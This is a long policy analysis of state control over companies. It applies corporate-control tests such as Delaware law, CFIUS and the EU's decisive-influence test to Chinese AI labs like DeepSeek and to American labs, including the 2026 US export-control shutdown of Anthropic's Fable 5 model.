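State companies do not always obey the state body that owns them. In March 2010 SASAC, which owned most of CGN, told 78 state companies whose main business was not property to leave the property market. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had done so, and many had expanded their property business. This weakens the European Commission's inference in the CGN case, which relied largely on SASAC's powers over managers and investment plans. SASAC may have controlled nuclear power more firmly than property, but its formal powers alone could not show that.

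When the state did get these companies to comply, it often acted as a regulator. In 2013 China's price regulator called in executives of two state-owned liquor makers, Maotai and Wuliangye, and warned them that their minimum resale prices broke competition law. Both companies announced they would drop the policy. Milhaupt and Zheng point out that the state could have given the instruction through the companies' boards, but instead treated the companies as it might have treated private firms.

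Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founder or controller of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies had belonged to a state or Communist Party body, such as a local People's Congress. The same was true of eight of the ten largest internet companies. These ties are weak evidence of control, because the bodies have little power and a founder may join to gain influence over officials. Milhaupt and Zheng think that large Chinese companies have often captured parts of the state, winning subsidies and protection by making themselves useful to it. If they are right, close ties show influence in both directions.

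Three other channels come closer to formal powers.

Chinese company law provides for a Communist Party organisation inside companies, including private ones. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, has a Party committee in its main domestic company. But the law doesn't specify what such a committee does, and Milhaupt and colleagues report that outsiders can only speculate. An organisation chart wouldn't show whether a committee organises study sessions or approves senior appointments.

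"Special management shares" are easier to assess because they carry formal rights. A state fund owns 1% of the ByteDance company that runs Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. That stake gives an official of China's internet regulator a board seat and influence over content, including a say in who is editor-in-chief. State-backed investors have taken similar 1% stakes in two Alibaba units. A careful index would include these rights, but counting only shares would put the state's influence at almost nothing.

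The broadest power comes from Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. On paper this is close to a level 4 power, though only for intelligence work. It applies to every company in the country, so it cannot explain why the state might control one firm more than another.

### Evidence that the state often stays out

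Zhou, Zhang and Puchniak (2025), in *The Overlooked Reality of Shareholder Activism in China*, tested the common view that politics decides disputes inside Chinese companies. They collected 156 major campaigns from 2007 to 2023 in which shareholders pressed a listed company for changes. Private shareholders won 57% of their campaigns against the largest state-owned companies, the "national champions". If political power decided the results, these wins should have been rare. Investors controlled by the central government lost more than half of their campaigns against private companies.

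In one case, small investors organised on a social media platform under an anonymous leader called "Legend of the Red Scarf". They got the shipping group China COSCO to pay a generous dividend after more than a decade without one.

ECGI's *The Hidden Reality of Shareholder Activism in China* found one clear candidate for political interference. The carmaker FAW Car appeared to ignore a shareholder vote in which 97.3% rejected a delay to its promised reorganisation. Its status as a national champion may have protected it.

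These results are good evidence that the Chinese state does not settle every dispute in favour of its own companies. They are weaker evidence about what it does when it cares about the result. Higher dividends were already government policy, so COSCO's small investors were asking for something the state also wanted. Zhou and colleagues also found no case of a local state investor attempting a campaign against a national champion, and they accept that politics may prevent some campaigns. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling people only in important matters, because constant interference would discourage them. A state that behaved this way would lose or ignore most ordinary disputes but still get its way in the few it cared about.

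### TikTok and the government influence test

Puchniak, with two other scholars, also sees a test based on state leverage emerging in the law on corporate nationality. Milhaupt and colleagues call it the "government influence test". Under this test, leverage includes Party committees, special management shares, golden shares, duties to cooperate with intelligence services, and laws that reshape how a company governs itself.

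The American law on TikTok rests on similar reasoning. Its definition of foreign control includes an ordinary ownership threshold of 20%, but it also covers companies "subject to the direction or control" of people in an adversary country. To stay in the United States, TikTok needed a sale that ended any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, its owner at the time, including cooperation on its video recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, stressing that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work.

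The Court had to consider what China could do, and did not need proof that China had used TikTok in this way. This test makes sense for a security risk, since a government may not want to wait until somebody has misused the data, but it is a much weaker measure of control. Milhaupt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether ByteDance's ties to the Chinese state gave China a realistic route to American data, which TikTok stored in the United States. The test also has no scale, so nobody can say how many of these ties are enough. Milhaupt and colleagues ask whether it might even make U.S. Steel and Pirelli state-owned enterprises.

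The sale itself provided better evidence of Chinese power. Under export rules from 2020, ByteDance needed Beijing's approval to transfer its recommendation algorithm abroad, so China could effectively block any deal that included it. ByteDance licensed the algorithm instead of handing it over. In March 2026, shareholders in Alphabet and Meta asked a court to rule that this licence is a link the law forbids.

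### Chinese AI labs on the five decisions

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies. The state influences them through what Paul Triolo calls "state steering", a mix of legal and informal powers that varies from one decision to the next.

**What to build.** *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) studies the state as an investor, regulator and customer of companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. As an investor, the state typically holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while founders and managers run the business. Local governments use subsidies and tax breaks more than orders to encourage firms to follow national plans. As a customer, the state limits what companies may do with its data, so many train their products on public, synthetic or private data. This makes them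 less dependent on the state than outsiders often assume.

Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and not necessarily autocratic. They relied on company constitutions, contracts, regulations and press reports, and they acknowledge that public information does not capture every channel of influence. These sources would be unlikely to record an official's phone call, for example.

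Advice on which chips to buy is one informal means of control that has become public. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A lab that must switch to less capable chips can still choose its research, but it may have to train smaller models or spend longer on training. This looks more like a power to delay than a veto, provided the lab can get enough chips from Chinese makers.

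**When to deploy.** Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers general chatbots. Officials can withhold registration, so the power is at level 3. It does not cover models a company uses only internally.

A state can use export controls to limit whom a firm sells to. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and AI agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposal covers transferring or licensing a model abroad, or running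 it on foreign servers, but that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and software connections. A lab would therefore need the state's consent to transfer a model abroad, but not to sell foreigners access to it.

Days after the proposal, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won approval for global use of their models (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, 2026). The same account said AI companies could keep commercialising "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The new controls were still only a proposal. The two labs may have registered because they were afraid to wait, or because official approval would reassure foreign customers.

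**Whom to hire.** The state has no known general veto over a private lab's staff, but it can restrict where they travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. China also barred the founders of Manus, an AI agent start-up, from leaving the country while it reviewed Meta's purchase of the company, even though Manus had moved its headquarters and staff to Singapore before the purchase. Travel limits don't decide whom a lab employs, but they make it harder for its best people to leave for a foreign rival.

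**What to publish.** Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that this would end, but the releases have continued (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If the October proposal takes effect, publishing weights that foreigners can download would probably need approval, a level 3 power. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the releases, though it isn't doing so now.

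| Decision | Formal power | Informal influence |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Minority shareholder rights at some companies | Subsidies, computing power and advice on chips |
| When to deploy | Level 3 for public services in China | Official guidance |
| Whom to sell to | Level 3 for transfers of models abroad, if the proposal takes effect | Talks with leading companies |
| Whom to hire | No known general veto; exit bans on individuals | Advice against foreign travel |
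| What to publish | Probably level 3 for open weights, if the proposal takes effect | Public signals about openness and security |

The sale of a company belongs beside the grid, and China has openly used its power over such sales. On 27 April 2026 its planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to withdraw their deal, the first prohibition under the country's rules for security reviews of foreign investment. Milhaupt and colleagues note that China claimed this authority although Manus had moved to Singapore. The order is stronger evidence than anything in the table's right-hand column, because the company clearly wanted the deal and the state prohibited it.

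### Telling obedience from agreement

A company's wishes are usually less clear. When a Chinese lab publishes its weights while Xi praises openness, outsiders can't tell from the release whether the lab is obeying him, wants foreign developers to use its models, or helped write the policy. The last is plausible, since Cheng and Lim find that AI companies take part in shaping the rules they follow.

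Counting how often a state overrules a company doesn't measure the state's real authority. Suppose two agencies each review a lab that understands 90% of its own proposals. The first agency understands 10% of them and would object to 80% if it understood them all, so it overrules the lab about 7% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8). The second understands 60% and would object to only 13%, so it also overrules the lab about 7% of the time. The first agency has almost no real authority and the second has a great deal, even though they overrule the lab about equally often.

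Aghion and Tirole add that a count of overruled proposals needs correcting for self-censorship, because people stop making proposals they expect to be overruled. They suggest asking who benefits from the decisions and whom others in the organisation try to win over. If foreign customers who want a Chinese model visit officials before the lab, that suggests the officials make the decision.

A company's refusal is usually more informative than its compliance. If a company turns down an official request and nothing happens, compliance was probably optional. If it is then denied a licence it had good reason to expect, other companies will take the next request more seriously, and anyone measuring control should too. The state companies that stayed in property after 2010 are an example of refusal without consequences. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models is also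 informative, because the company refused in public and the government responded.

Refusals are biased evidence of a state's control, because companies tend to refuse when they expect to go unpunished. If no company in a country refuses, the state could be very powerful, or the companies could be willing to comply anyway. A company that refuses may also be punished for some other reason, so it helps to compare it with similar companies that complied.

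When companies never refuse the state, the best time to test who decides is when the state changes its mind and the company's interests stay the same. If Beijing turned against open weights while publishing them still won Chinese labs customers abroad, the labs' next releases would be far better evidence of who decides than all their releases so far. It would help to know which labs depend most on state funds, chips and contracts, because if the state controls labs through their dependence, those labs should change first.

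## Which decisions of American AI labs has the US government taken?

It is easier to tell obedience from agreement at American labs than at Chinese ones, because two American labs announced in June 2026 that the government had changed their plans. Anthropic switched off a model three days after releasing it, and OpenAI held back one it was about to launch. Both cases concerned deployment. The government's power over the other four decisions is narrower or less tested, and none of its power depends on owning shares. The table scores federal power over the leading American labs in December 2026, on the same grid used for Lockheed Martin.

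| Decision | Level | Scope | Legal basis | Cost of refusing | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | 0 | New research and training; arguably 4 for orders of models a lab already sells | Defense Production Act, for orders only | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Threatened |
| When to deploy | 3 | The most capable closed models | Export-control law, beside a voluntary review | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation | Yes |
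| Whom to sell to | 3 | Foreign users and some military work; arguably 4 for sales to the government | Export-control and procurement law; Defense Production Act | As above, or loss of contracts | Yes, but the Defense Production Act only as a threat |
| Whom to hire | 3 | Work on classified systems or export-controlled models | Security rules for contractors; export-control law | Loss of classified contracts, or export penalties | Yes |
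| What to publish | 3 | Classified or export-controlled information; 0 for most research | Secrecy and export-control law | Prosecution | No known case at a lab |

### Testing before release

The government's part in deployment began with voluntary testing. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their new models before public release. Anthropic had worked with the government on similar tests for nearly two years. Testing gives officials information but no power to stop a release, so it would be level 1 even if compulsory.

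In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The announcement prompted Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattack to count as "covered frontier models".

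The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. A lab that takes part can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The lab can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days. If the partners had the model for another four weeks, for example, the public would get it almost two months after the government did.

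The White House said the aim was to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's cyber defences. In a post quoted by Newsday, it denied overseeing all new models and called such oversight "government overreach".

Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security points out that the President would have needed an existing or new statute to create a licensing system lawfully. On its own, the order gives the government no power over a lab that does not take part. But the clause limits only that section. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

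### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government directed the company on 12 June to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier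 model.

The directive formally restricted whom Anthropic could sell to. It became a worldwide recall only because the company could not sort its users by nationality. A lab that had checked its users' nationalities could have kept selling to Americans, so labs now have a reason to build such checks. If they do, a similar directive would affect deployment less, even though the government's legal power would be the same.

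The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that officials may have feared that a group linked to China would gain access to Mythos, though its sources are anonymous.

Anthropic objected that weaker models already on sale could do what the report described. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop essentially all new frontier model releases. The company had an interest in playing down the problem. CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Outsiders can measure the power the government used, but they can't really judge whether it had good reason to use it without seeing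 its evidence.

The directive lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The directive counts as a veto rather than a delay because it ended when officials lifted it, not when a fixed period ran out.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic changed its product before the controls ended. It worked with the government to train a new filter against the reported problem. The filter also flags harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of joint work ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

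The company's own list, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is longer. It promised to:

- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them
- tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and show them its reports on hostile users before publication
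- set up teams and set aside a significant amount of computing power for joint research with the government
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic was already doing some of this, so the directive doesn't explain all of it. But the third promise has little to do with the fault that prompted the shutdown. The Commerce Department could presumably bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises, which makes them similar to the commitments that the European Commission can make binding on a single provider.

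### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

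Altman's statement is unusually good evidence of influence because he says what OpenAI would have done otherwise. He doesn't say why it complied. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which seems likely. OpenAI may also have shared some of the government's concern, but this seems unlikely because Altman called the result bad news.

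The administration soon took a larger part in choosing early customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a programme that gave selected organisations early access to powerful cybersecurity models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could get the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases by private companies. The government could lack a formal approval role even if no lab would release a model without asking it first.

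### The unpublished framework

The administration completed its framework for testing AI models at the start of August. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published it.

Much of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who discussed it with reporters. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American companies' models whose weights anyone can download. The framework was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to take part.

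Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026). So the labs most likely to face the review helped write its rules, and the government and the labs influenced each other. Smaller companies had less insight into the process. Some makers of open models worried that customers would prefer closed models because the government had tested them.

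Under one reported term, a lab would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days and limit its own employees' access to it (Fortune, 2026). Labs use their newest models to write code and do research, so a month of limited access could also slow work on the next model. A rule about release would then give the government some power over what a lab builds, or at least how quickly.

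### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. They let the administration set standards for models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public can have them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the June order "de facto involuntary" preapproval. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) added that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

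He also says the June directive starkly contradicts the order's promise not to create licensing. The directive went against the spirit of that promise but not its wording, which didn't cover export controls.

The review still differs from drug approval, because a lab can skip it and release its model anyway. But the government may then order the lab to withdraw the model. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards.

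How much this risk deters a lab depends on how much a shutdown would hurt it. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, while a review can take 30, so a lab that cared only about days of lost sales might do better to skip the review, even if it were certain of another shutdown of the same length. If labs still submit their models, it may be because they can prepare the launch during the review, or because they expect a shutdown to hurt them beyond the lost days. It would cut off customers who had built products on the model, and nobody could tell those customers when it would end.

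Secrecy strengthens Conner's case. The example of the English housing associations suggested that a power to approve decisions gives more control when officials can refuse freely. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a similar point about AI developers, whose main products the government could suspend with little warning under criteria the public has never seen. A lab that had read the framework would know more than the public, but part of the standard is classified, and the June directive didn't come from the framework.

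"Licensing" seems a fair description of the three leading labs' practical position in the summer of 2026, but a poor one for the industry as a whole. The score of 3 for deployment rests mainly on the June directive. The government can sometimes get a similar result without issuing an order, as its request to OpenAI shows.

### The September accord and later releases

On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Some companies were already doing parts of this.

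Trump called the accord "morally binding". The auditors' findings go to the company's own board, so the accord by itself leaves the government at level 0. That could change if Congress or regulators later turn the steps into law, a possibility noted in the text. Trump also mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. Days later, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead a new group that included the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary. If that group could demand the auditors' reports, the government would be at level 1.

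The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman presented this kind of decision as the company pacing itself. A delayed release is evidence of state control only if something connects the delay to the state.

A smooth release is just as hard to interpret, because a lab that had satisfied officials in private would launch its model in the same way as a lab that officials had left alone. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale on 9 November and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These launches therefore don't lower the government's score.

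### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While export controls cover sales to foreigners, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned sales to the government itself. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions, including Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work for it.

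Anthropic lost business but kept its terms of use. The US government did not force it to drop its limits, train a model without them or keep supplying the military. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, so courts have had no chance to decide whether a priority order can override a lab's terms.

The designation gave the government a veto over part of Anthropic's market. Any customer may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, and that alone is not control. But an ordinary customer can't formally declare a supplier a security risk and tell its contractors to stop using the product in their work for it. The designation did not score 4, because Anthropic could still refuse the sale.

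Courts have disagreed on whether the government may do this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

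The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning could apply to other labs, because every lab that trains and updates its own models can influence them. It also helps to explain what the Pentagon wanted, since a lab that can change how a model behaves, or decline to serve it for some uses, has real authority over what the military does with it, regardless of the contract's terms.

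The punishment probably affected other labs too. The government acted against Anthropic the day before OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on classified systems, and the Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI took note. But we can't tell from the timing which terms OpenAI would otherwise have demanded.

Different parts of the government also dealt with Anthropic differently. While the Pentagon was fighting the company in court, the Treasury and Commerce departments and several White House offices were working with it on the approach in the June order.

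### Staff

The June directive gave the government its clearest recent power over lab staff. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, much as arms-export rules cover a weapons maker's. Greenberg Traurig warns that such a restriction can also apply to employees who use a controlled model only through internal tools that send requests to it.

Anthropic's foreign employees could keep their jobs and use the company's other models, but a researcher hired to improve Fable 5 can't do much work without access to it. That is an inconvenience over 18 days. A year-long restriction might force a lab to reassign or replace people, which would give the government something close to a veto over whom the lab can usefully employ.

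Security clearances affect only the people at a lab who work on classified systems. Federal officials have no known right to appoint or dismiss a lab's chief executive.

### What to build and what to publish

There is very little public evidence that the US government has decided what a lab builds. It has not publicly forbidden a training run or ordered a new model from an unwilling company. Trump promised on the day of the accord that the government wouldn't limit AI development. Altman told CNBC the same day that OpenAI's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", but he described this as the company's own choice.

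The government influences labs' research and products mostly through agreements about other matters. Anthropic will devote new teams and reserved computing power to priorities it shares with the government, which slightly affects what it researches. The new filter for Fable 5 also changed the product, but only its safeguards.

There is just as little evidence that the government has taken over decisions about publication. The order's clause against mandatory licensing covers the publication of models as well as their release, and the framework exempts American open models. Export rules generally exclude technology that a company has already made public, which limits what the government can do once a lab has published its weights. Anthropic has promised to show officials its reports on hostile users before publishing them, which gives officials early notice but no right to change the text.

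Anthropic published its objections on the day it received the June directive and gave the exact time the letter arrived. So the government had not silenced the company, even while keeping its main product off the market. But if the California ruling was right, the government had already punished Anthropic for its speech, and other labs may have decided to keep their disagreements private, an effect that a grid of legal powers would not show.

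### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Two state officials obtained written terms from OpenAI without any new law. The company had to settle with the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it operated, before it could turn its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Attorneys general protect charitable assets, so they could have challenged the change in court. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings set out her conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta agreed on his with the company in a memorandum of understanding.

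The main terms concern who decides inside OpenAI. The nonprofit keeps control over who serves on the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

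| Term | Who holds the power | Level for the states |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | The nonprofit's safety committee | 0 |
| Choosing the company's directors | The nonprofit | 0 |
| Notice of major governance changes | The attorneys general | 1 |
| Enforcing the promises | The attorneys general, through the courts | 3 at most, over changes that would break them |

The states thus protected the committee's veto over deployment without holding it themselves. The attorneys general can act if OpenAI abolishes or ignores the committee, but they can't stop a model just because they think it is dangerous. This power is weaker than the federal government's in June 2026 but probably more durable, because it rests on public, written terms that OpenAI accepted.

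OpenAI's bargain with the attorneys general partly resembles the golden share in U.S. Steel. In both cases, a company needed officials to allow a transaction, and the officials used that need to get terms that would outlast it. But the President received vetoes over U.S. Steel's business, while the attorneys general left business decisions with OpenAI and its nonprofit.

### What the labs want, and what Congress might do

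The labs object mostly to how the federal government uses its power, rather than to the power itself. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but called for a fair and transparent process set out in law. That would be a level 3 power. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disliked case-by-case decisions and wanted the administration to codify its reviews. Five Democratic senators complained in a letter about the administration's "unpredictable approach".

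Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would still be level 3, but a judge would make the final decision, so officials would have less control than they had over Fable 5. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

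The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but to require public disclosure and court review. Congress might also keep the power to override the restriction. This arrangement would be level 2 if the time limit were firm, or level 3 if officials could keep renewing the restriction.

Either proposal would give the government less freedom than it had in June 2026 but make its power harder to undo. The Atlantic Council notes that an administration can reverse executive measures as easily as it made them, while a law would also bind the next administration.

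## Where would each test place a frontier AI lab?

Lawmakers and officials wrote their tests of control for shareholders, exporters, merging firms and foreign buyers, not for a government and a domestic AI lab. The table below therefore treats each government as if it were an ordinary investor under Delaware law, a foreign investor under the CFIUS rule, and the government of a non-market economy for the separate-rate questions. The entries are inferences from the tests, not rulings by any court or agency.

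Anthropic represents the leading American labs because the government has already taken two of its models off the market. The table covers three cases: Anthropic as it was in December 2026, with a 5% government stake that carries no votes or board seat, and without the stake but under a hypothetical law that requires official approval before each release. Under that law, officials could refuse approval for any reason connected with national security and would have no deadline for deciding.

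The Chinese lab is DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6% of its main company once indirect holdings are included, according to WireScreen (2026). A funding round in June 2026 valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion, the South China Morning Post reported. All but one of the outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes. The exception, The Decoder reports, was a state-backed AI fund that invested directly and kept its voting rights. The fund reportedly put in about 1 billion yuan, according to the crypto exchange MEXC. If so, it owns about 0.25% of DeepSeek.

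| Test | Anthropic, December 2026 | With a 5% non-voting stake | Under an approval law | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's controlling stockholder | No | No | No | No; the founder has control |
| CFIUS definition | Arguably yes, over release | Same | Probably yes, over release | Arguably yes, over release in China |
| EU decisive influence | Probably not | Probably not | Arguably yes | Arguable |
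| Separate-rate questions | Probably independent | Probably independent | Doubtful | Probably independent, if it can prove it |
| WTO public body | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Eight statistical indicators | Private | Private | Probably private | Probably private |
| State Influence Index | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Near 0, or 25 to 50 |

The stake changes none of the seven answers for Anthropic. The approval law changes four of them, even though it gives the government no shares.

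### Entries a careful reader might dispute

**CFIUS and Anthropic.** If a foreign investor could take Anthropic's best models off the market by sending a letter, CFIUS would almost certainly call that control. Its definition covers powers that go unused and powers held through "other means". The June directive also kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from the models, which is close to one of the matters the definition lists, decisions about staff with access to sensitive technology. The objection to calling this control is that the government was using its legal powers. If those count as "other means", then the FDA controls every American drug maker, which hardly anyone believes. A law requiring government approval for model releases would settle whether the government has a veto over them, but not whether that kind of veto should count as control.

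**EU decisive influence and Anthropic.** The EU test exempts a state's public powers unless their aim or effect is to give the state decisive influence over the company. The government's stated aim was security. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the directive rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported.

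The effect is harder to judge. The best evidence of influence over strategy is a promise Anthropic made to get the controls lifted. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick saying that the company agreed to work with the government on "releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". If officials used that promise to bargain over which models Anthropic trains, they would be influencing its business plan. There is no public sign that they have. Anthropic also still sets its own budget and chooses its own managers, so the answer for now seems to be "probably not".

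The approval law would require officials' consent for every new model. The European Commission recognises that a veto over new product lines can give control in a highly innovative market, so the exemption would be hard to keep if officials could refuse freely. Statisticians would probably still call the lab private, because the law would cover only one kind of decision, while the English housing regulator's powers covered several.

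A 5% stake without votes could still matter under the EU's decisive influence test, because dependence on a large customer can amount to control if it comes with a "structural link" such as a shareholding. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the company as still relying heavily on federal contracts, so with a stake the government would have both the dependence and the link. But Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to its recalled model, so it has plenty of other customers. The stake would matter more at a lab that sold mainly to the state.

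**The separate-rate questions and the approval law.** Anthropic sets its own prices, signs its own contracts, picks its managers and keeps its earnings, so it should pass the four questions about independence in fact. Independence in law is less certain, because restrictive conditions on an exporter's licence count against it. The June directive required one named exporter to get a licence, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the government's steps "targeted, company-specific actions". Anthropic probably passes anyway, since border controls generally don't count under the test. That exception would not cover an approval law that also applied to releases at home, and conditions attached to each approval could make the lab fail. The Commerce Department uses this test for goods, so it is unlikely ever to have to decide whether an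 AI lab passes.

**The State Influence Index and DeepSeek.** If the index counts only formal rights, DeepSeek would score near zero, because the state fund's votes are negligible. But *Who controls the defence industry?* puts companies such as Dassault, Saab and South Korea's Hanwha in a category called "family delegation". The state has leverage over these companies but owns no shares in them, and they typically score 25 to 50. DeepSeek fits that description quite well, except that it has a founder instead of a family.

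That range for DeepSeek is as puzzling as Dassault's score, since American arms makers face similar leverage and score between 0 and 8. The researchers suggest that a family gives the state a stable, identifiable person to deal with. That may make influence easier, but it seems a weak reason to add 25 or more points to an index of formal rights, so the lower placement is probably better.

### Why the answers differ

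As one might expect, the tests based on shares show no state control of an American lab. Under Delaware law and the State Influence Index, the government has no control of Anthropic in any of the table's three versions, even though the approval law would let it stop every new model. One might also expect the tests based on who decides to count that power as a veto over releases.

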